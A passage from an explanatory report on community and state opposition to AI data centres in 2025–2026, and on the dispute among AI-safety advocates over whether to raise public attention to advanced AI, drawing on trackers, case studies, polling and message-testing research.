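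People can picture these effects in a place they know. The decision is also often made by a few council members whom residents can meet, and who may have won their seats by a few hundred votes. Plans for missile bases near American suburbs provoked similar local opposition in 1969. People worried about advanced AI itself have no equivalent local hearing where they can object.

Secrecy made many disputes worse. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, Gutierrez (2026) studied seven disputes for the climate company Carbon Direct and found that lack of openness was the most consistent complaint. Developers had often asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements or had used a shell company to hide who would use the data centre. In Indianapolis, residents did not learn for nearly six months that Google was behind one proposal.

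Direct experience explains less of the polling results. Fortune (2026) reported that 23 per cent of Americans thought there might be a data centre near their home, including only 8 per cent who were sure. Most of Gallup's respondents were therefore judging a hypothetical data centre, and many would probably never attend a hearing about a real one.

### How much opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counts opposition groups and the projects they affect. The number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Growth then almost stopped. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 843 groups in the second quarter, with at least one in every state except Hawaii.

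Two other organisations publish totals. Heatmap News covers energy and climate, and Relae is the new name of Carbon Direct.

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
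| Heatmap News | January–September 2026 | Not given | $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap News | July–September 2026 | Not given | $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The figures for 2025 come from Fortune (2026), those for early 2026 from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and those for the spring from TechSpot. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives its own totals. For Relae, the number of projects comes from Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) and their value from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

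Counting delayed projects along with cancelled ones can make a total much larger. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that only $18 billion of that total had been blocked. Gutierrez's summary says that opposition "resulted in the cancellation" of more than $170 billion of investment in 46 projects. But 14 of those projects were only stalled, three developers had withdrawn and revised their plans, and officials had formally denied only seven projects.

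Developers may bring a project back after withdrawing it or losing a vote. Google withdrew its Indianapolis proposal minutes before the council's vote, which let it apply again after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial. A developer in San Marcos, Texas, lost a council vote in August 2025, returned with stricter limits on water use and lost again in February 2026. None of these trackers' totals shows how much of the money went to another site.

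The values are rough too. Heatmap News thinks its total is too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. But developers sometimes propose more sites than they intend to use, so some cancelled projects might never have gone ahead. Figures from Relae and Heatmap News for the same three months differ by a factor of two. It is still safe to conclude that cancellations rose steeply from 2024 to 2026, because the trackers all show this.

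### Amazon in Warrenton

Warrenton, a town of about 10,000 people in northern Virginia, changed its zoning rules in 2021 to let the council allow data centres by special permit. Amazon bought land there for $39 million and applied to build one. The planning commission recommended refusing the permit, and residents complained about secrecy, the loss of rural character and how close the building would be to homes and a school. The actor Robert Duvall spoke against it at the council's hearing in February 2023. The council approved the permit by four votes to three.

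After the vote, Citizens for Fauquier County, a local civic group opposed to the permit, backed a lawsuit to obtain the town's records. The group was more than fifty years old and could pay for a long fight. In November 2024 all four council members who had voted for the permit lost their seats. The new council reversed the approval, and a Virginia court later ruled that the permit was illegal, as Gutierrez recounts.

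The council approved the project in 2023 in front of its opponents, so public attention alone was not enough to stop it. The opponents won because they were still organised 21 months later and because a small number of votes could replace the council's one-vote majority. The court might have struck down the permit whatever the election result, so the win cannot be credited to voters alone.

Other places had less success. Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data centre, but the developer sued and the township settled. Fortune reports that construction began weeks after the rejection.

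### Moratoria in the states

Local disputes soon reached state politics. Data Center Watch found that legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and that members of both parties proposed moratoria in a total of 14 states. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project that local people wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

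New York's legislature passed a one-year data centre moratorium in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). It would have covered data centres using more than 20 megawatts of power (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a narrower pause on 14 July, which suspends state environmental permits for up to a year, but only for projects of 50 megawatts or more (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026).

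Hochul took little immediate risk because, as Izaguirre (2026) points out in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, the state had hardly any data centre industry to upset. The order may still matter later, because developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters.

Texas had much more to lose, but on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited every data centre waiting to join its grid. The requests came to about 474 gigawatts (Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), roughly five times the state's record demand. Abbott cited grid reliability, and with a queue that long he might have acted even without protests. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026),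 the order could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others. Industry leaders supported the audit (Cobler (2026), in *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*). By 18 November, two weeks after the election, state regulators were reviewing permits again (Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes how some local governments are now acting before anyone proposes a data centre. Even Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres and gets much of its tax revenue from them, voted in September to pause new applications.

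### Electricity bills and tax breaks

When a utility builds a power line or a substation, regulators usually let it recover the cost from all its customers over many years. If a data centre needs the line but pays only ordinary rates, households may cover part of the cost, and more if the data centre closes early or uses less power than its owner predicted. One resident quoted by Fortune said the bill goes to "the people, the consumers of the utility".

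Data centres can also raise the price of power itself. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, holds auctions to ensure there will be enough power stations to meet peak demand. In the July 2024 auction, the price in most of the region rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, and PJM's independent monitor attributed most of the extra cost to data centres. The effect varies by place, and a large customer that pays its full share can lower other people's bills by helping to pay for lines and power stations the utility already has.

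Voters notice electricity bills. In November 2025, Democrats in Georgia won two seats on the commission that sets the state's electricity rates, each with about 60 per cent of the vote, after campaigning on rising bills and data centres. Bills had also risen for other reasons, including the cost of the new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant.

Some states have shifted costs onto large data centres. Since 2025, regulators in Ohio have required large new data centres served by the utility AEP to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to twelve years. In March 2026 South Dakota's governor signed two laws that make large data centres cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. Tax breaks for data centres also face opposition. Hochul wants New York to repeal its exemptions, and *$98 Billion in Data Centers Blocked in Single Quarter*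 reports that disputes over tax breaks had already suspended large projects in Minnesota and South Dakota in 2025.

Companies have also made promises. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would pay enough for electricity to keep its costs off other customers' bills, and would stop asking for local property tax breaks. In March Microsoft and several other technology companies signed a similar pledge at the White House. These pledges are voluntary, unlike the Ohio rule, and outsiders will find it hard to check whether a company has covered all the costs it caused. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* reports that developers now hire consultants to run town halls and draft agreements on benefits for local people.

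### Has opposition slowed AI?

Construction has not slowed so far. Guckes and Bell's *Industry News & Trends Data Center Report* put American spending on new data centres at $81.5 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $72.5 billion for all of 2025. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that growth was continuing despite moratoria and cancellations. But projects starting now received their permits earlier, so the cancellations of 2026 would mostly reduce construction in 2027 and later.

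The cancelled capacity was small in 2025. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports at least 4.7 gigawatts, compared with a forecast that American data centres will need 106 gigawatts by 2035. The losses in 2026 look more serious. The $260 billion that Heatmap News counted is almost a third of the $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to invest that year, though the cancelled projects' budgets would have been spread over several years.

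Local opposition is only one cause of data centre delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a report that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late. It lists power limits and shortages of grid equipment alongside local resistance. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes such high estimates, though it has found serious delays at particular sites.

Opposition may have a larger effect on where companies build. Gutierrez checked who lived within three miles of the 46 projects. Only four sites were in areas in the top fifth nationally for share of non-white residents, and only two were in the top fifth for low incomes. A random selection of 46 American neighbourhoods would have about nine in each group. Poorer places may therefore be less able to stop data centres and end up with more of them. However, the study did not look at the projects that went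 ahead, so developers may have proposed fewer in poor areas.

### Investment abroad and unpaid costs

Supporters of the industry argue that a refused data centre will still get built, perhaps in another country, which would gain the jobs, the taxes and some control over AI. They also warn that delays could help China. The Trump administration wants to build quickly for that reason, and the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) describes the polls as a sign that the administration may be losing public support.

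There is little evidence yet that opposition is sending projects abroad. OpenAI announced a very large campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, before most of the American cancellations. Cheap energy and foreign governments' money are sufficient reasons to build there. Companies may also meet resistance abroad, since TechSpot reports similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Moving to another American county is easier and probably more common.

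Residents can answer that the projects look profitable partly because other people bear some of the costs. A developer that does not pay for noise, strained water supplies or new power lines will build too much, or in the wrong places. Opposition then forces it to pay or leave. This is a good argument for rules like Ohio's, which make the developer pay and let it decide whether the project is still worthwhile. It is a weaker one for a moratorium, which also stops projects that would be profitable even if the developer covered all these costs. Mills made a similar point when she vetoed Maine's bill.

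### No new rules for AI models

The moratoria, electricity rules and tax changes do not regulate how companies train, test or release AI models. New York also has a safety law for AI developers, but Hochul signed it seven months before she ordered the state's pause on data centres.

The proposal for a national pause comes closest to connecting local opposition to data centres with policy on advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to ban new data centres, and Sanders has argued that a halt would give democracy time to catch up with AI. Congress has not adopted the idea. Most local campaigns would also be hard to turn into support for a pause, because a town that wins cheaper power or a quieter site has got what it asked for.

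## The dispute over whether to raise public attention to AI

People who want better policy on advanced AI disagree about whether they need crowds like those at data centre hearings. Some think companies will keep getting the policies they want until many more voters care. Others think public attention would produce bad laws, and that specialists should settle the hardest questions while few people are watching. Both sides include people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they disagree mostly about politics.

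### The campaigners' case

PauseAI, a campaign group that started in 2023, wants a treaty to halt development of the most powerful AI. Its *Theory of Change* holds that politicians will open negotiations only after the public knows about the danger and supports action, and the politicians themselves feel responsible. PauseAI UK argues that "deep buy-in across the public is necessary to overcome industry lobbying". The group wants to turn unorganised concern into organised pressure and sustain it for long enough to have an effect. It says that one member of the European Parliament agreed with PauseAI but said she could not act without public support. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of a pause, similarly argues that many politicians are receptive but need to know that their constituents will back them.

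ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence, thinks the main obstacle is ignorance. According to its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, most of the lawmakers and journalists the group reaches have never heard the danger described plainly, and a single honest conversation often persuades them. ControlAI reports that in Britain it began by contacting every lawmaker, and that a year later more than 110 had recognised superintelligence as a national security threat.

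Both sides can cite that result. The lawmakers changed their minds in private briefings, which suggests that advocates can make progress without a mass movement. But Britain still has no law restricting superintelligence, and a campaigner would say that politicians who agree with a cause don't act on it when few of their voters raise it.

### Scandals that led to regulation

Culpepper, who developed the idea of quiet politics, has since studied how it ends. He and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote *Billionaire Backlash*, a book about corporate scandals, and discussed it with Matt Grossmann in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). Culpepper and Lee surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade and showed some of them published news stories about real scandals. Those who read the stories consistently favoured regulating companies more than those who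 did not. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to work best, but they did little better than plain accounts of what the company had done.

One explanation of how scandals lead to regulation is that many voters resent large companies but have no occasion to show it. A scandal gives everyone the same simple story at the same time, and politicians can no longer assume that nobody will notice what they do. Someone persistent then has to turn the anger into a law.

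| Scandal | What already existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs emails, 2010 | A financial reform bill that Republicans were blocking | The Dodd-Frank Act |
| Edward Snowden's leaks, 2013 | An EU privacy bill that lobbyists were weakening | The General Data Protection Regulation |
| Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, 2018 | A ballot proposal by Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer | California's privacy law |

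In the Goldman Sachs case, a Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin went through about two million emails and found that the bank's staff had disparaged investments they were selling to clients. Republicans still disliked the reform bill, but within days they stopped blocking it because they did not want to defend the bank on television.

Companies opposed each American law after it passed. In 2018 Congress loosened Dodd-Frank for a group of banks that included Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. California's legislature passed its privacy law partly so that legislators could amend it later. When companies began to weaken the law, Mactaggart put a second measure on the 2020 ballot that legislators could strengthen but not weaken. It passed with about 56 per cent of the vote.

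Other scandals changed little. Reports that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming made American Democrats want more regulation but did not change Republicans' views. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, people in both parties agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud, but left-leaning outlets blamed weak regulation while right-leaning ones blamed his character. Lee concedes that scandals might have a small effect on average. He and Culpepper set out to explain how reform is possible, not how often it happens.

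In all three successful cases, somebody had drafted a text before the public became angry. The text got enough votes because of the scandal, but the scandal probably could not have produced the details. Opponents of raising attention also stress early drafting.

### Leicht's argument

*Seductive Salience* (Leicht, 2026) makes the fullest case against trying to raise public attention to AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, starts from the claim that voters will notice that AI is important well before they can tell what it is doing. Its benefits, such as faster growth, are spread thinly and hard to trace to AI, while local job losses are easy to see. The dangers that worry him most, such as help with biological weapons, may give little warning. He concludes that people will blame AI for some harms it did not cause and overlook some it could cause.

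Politicians will then fit AI into the causes they already have. Bernie Sanders can use it in his case against corporations, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley can use it in his case against big technology companies. The strength of any new rules will depend more on the economy and that month's other news than on how dangerous AI is. Leicht concludes that AI policy is more volatile when AI gets more public attention.

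He concludes that advocates should treat two kinds of issue differently. Some issues need public backing or will get attention whatever anyone does. For example, Congress would never quietly agree to redistribute large sums to people who lose their jobs to AI. On these issues, he advises advocates to prepare proposals that politicians will want to use when the issue comes up. If a candidate plans to campaign on jobs, advocates might persuade them that a general rise in corporate tax would be as popular as a special tax on AI use and would work better. Attention also helps to stop a bill, because opponents do not have to agree on an alternative. When the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in 2025, artists in Nashville and people who feared extinction only had to agree on opposing the ban.

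Other issues need exact drafting, and a rough version of a good policy on them may do more harm than no policy. Leicht counts international treaties and safety rules for the most advanced models among these issues. A heavy-handed safety rule might lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public would have less influence over them. He wants advocates on both sides to use their political money to keep such issues out of campaigns while specialists work out a compromise.

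Leicht's main example of what can go wrong is the bill from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Safety advocates had helped interest both politicians in the subject. He thinks that the two would have turned against AI anyway, and that their bill is ineffective and has almost no chance of passing.

His earlier essay, *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), gave further reasons to avoid a mass movement. The right demands keep changing as the technology does, so a movement formed to demand a halt at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can change their demands and still measure their progress by counting deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Officials might also dismiss genuine public concern if they learned that safety donors had paid to organise some of it. He prefers small groups with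 a constituency of their own, such as Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people.

Later events weaken one of his examples. He says the campaign for Britain to leave the EU could not transfer its supporters to another cause, citing the weakness of the UK Independence Party after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, a former leader of that party, went on to lead Reform UK, which was ahead in national polls for much of 2025. A movement can change its demands and keep many of its supporters, although that does not make the new demands good policy.

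### Industry money and the threat of populism

The obvious objection to Leicht is that companies oppose rules and will spend heavily to prevent them. He accepts that if the industry refuses every compromise, advocates have good reason to turn to the public. But he thinks companies should anticipate this and accept moderate rules now to avoid much worse ones later. He also rejects the comparison with small charities fighting tobacco companies, because advocates of AI regulation have plenty of money and good connections in Washington.

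The campaigners' best reply is that a threat works only if companies believe it. If every advocate took Leicht's advice, companies could reasonably expect voters to stay indifferent and would have little reason to compromise. His strategy therefore depends partly on some advocates not following it. Campaigners can also point out that by late 2026, quiet work in Washington had produced only a small testing centre and no binding federal safety rules for developers.

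In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, which looks like the compromise Leicht hoped for. But the request came after public attention had started to rise, so the campaigners can also cite it in support of their position.

Leicht acknowledges that his advice works least well for issues that need exact drafting and will attract attention anyway. Safety rules for advanced models may now be among those issues. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a later conversation with him, opens by describing public attention to AI as very different from six months before.

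### How early AI policy became partisan

If Leicht is right, politicians should find it easier to agree on precise rules when few voters are following the issue. Jacobson and colleagues studied American states in such a period. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined the debates over four sets of AI rules that states passed between 2019 and 2022. Ninety-six per cent of the legislators supported careful management of AI, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

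The debates show how agreement broke down. Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept one that let the public inspect how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making certain employers report applicants' race.

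Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote, with industry groups on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had supported it, and only two witnesses had opposed it.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can divide the parties: how a bill defines the problem, what it requires, who supports it, and which existing policy dispute it resembles. They call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus", because Republicans could accept a mild rule as the final one while Democrats saw it as a first step.

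This complicates Leicht's argument. Few voters can have been following these bills, yet the parties still split over those that named racial bias or put more requirements on companies, so low attention did not protect detailed rules. It also did not keep out special interests, since a trade group for bail insurers, which would lose business if courts released more people without bail, was central to drafting Idaho's law. The study complicates the campaigners' argument too, because nearly everyone supported "careful management" but that support did little to predict how they would vote on a particular rule.

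Only about 2 per cent of the legislators replied to the survey, and the cases include only bills that passed. The study did not measure public attention, so it cannot show whether more attention would have helped.

### What message tests can show

Campaigners also disagree about what to tell the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Among the themes, jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last.

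The test came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, all of which want to mobilise the public. They have no obvious reason to favour one theme over another, but they had concluded before the test that warnings of extinction do not mobilise people. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

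Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the results do not show that people ignore every catastrophe. Help with such weapons is one of the main dangers of advanced AI. The method forces people to rank messages, so some theme must come last even if every theme is persuasive.

A bigger weakness is that nobody had to take any action. In the same project's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and thought retraining was their own responsibility. Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic message about jobs changed people's views without making them more willing to sign a petition. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a similar problem in a climate campaign. People said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages worked better in a trial on 350,000 people.

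Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, had sought funding in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* for experiments on messages about AI. In its March 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues had not included environmental damage, so their ranking might have been different with another list of harms. Extinction came last in both tests, the most consistent finding in this research.

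People can still change their minds about the risk of extinction from AI after a single talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. This fits ControlAI's experience with lawmakers, but the audience had chosen to come, and the survey didn't measure whether people acted on their beliefs.

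### Whether attention carries over to advanced AI

Trippenbach and colleagues think that even if jobs and children attract the most public attention, that attention can help with the risks of advanced AI. After a chatbot contributes to a child's suicide, for example, legislators might require companies to test models before release, submit to outside audits and accept liability for harm. The same requirements would help with larger dangers. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the public might be satisfied with age limits on chatbots unless campaigners keep linking concerns about jobs and children to those dangers.

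The American disputes over state AI laws suggest that public attention to one AI issue helps with others fairly well when one measure threatens several groups at once, but much less when politicians can satisfy the popular group separately. The child-safety groups and musicians who helped to defeat the proposed 2025 ban on such laws also saved state rules for developers of advanced AI. But if Marsha Blackburn had kept to her compromise, which made exceptions for children and artists, those groups would have got much of what they wanted and the rules for developers might not have survived.

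The fear that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms has less support. In experiments with about 10,800 Americans and Britons, Hoes and Gilardi found that such warnings increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate problems. Legislative time is more limited than public concern, however, and a committee that spends a year on chatbots for children may not get to anything else.

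Some campaigners are trying to build a wider coalition. PauseAI UK organised a march with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on existing harms, and each group brought the same number of people. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes opposition to concentrated power as common ground. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers who worry about superintelligence.

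### Questions of fact and questions about democracy

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could in principle establish, such as whether companies will compromise without public pressure and whether governments can fix a crude rule later. The NIH was able to relax its recombinant DNA guidelines by itself within three years, while loosening Europe's rules on GM crops required a vote by politicians and took decades. Leicht's concern about crude rules therefore applies more strongly to detailed laws than to laws that let a regulator adjust the details.

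Evidence cannot settle who should decide. Leicht says that the democratic objection "keeps me up", but he answers that voters elect representatives to work on problems during their terms and can judge the results afterwards. He would give policymakers until at least the next presidential election, in 2028. This is a reasonable defence of officials who negotiate without publicity, but a poor one of donors who pay to keep candidates off the subject, because voters cannot easily judge a record that no candidate will discuss. The delay also matters more if there is little time, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers, argues that a catastrophe may be only a few years away.

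Campaigners also have a democratic problem. Trippenbach and colleagues would use parents' fears for their children to help win rules against dangers that the same people ranked last. That is defensible if the rules also protect children and the campaigners are open about their other aims. ControlAI is more candid because it states the fear of extinction directly, but the message tests suggest that this will mobilise fewer people. Anyone who defends public pressure on democratic grounds would also have to accept the result if well-informed voters cared more about jobs.
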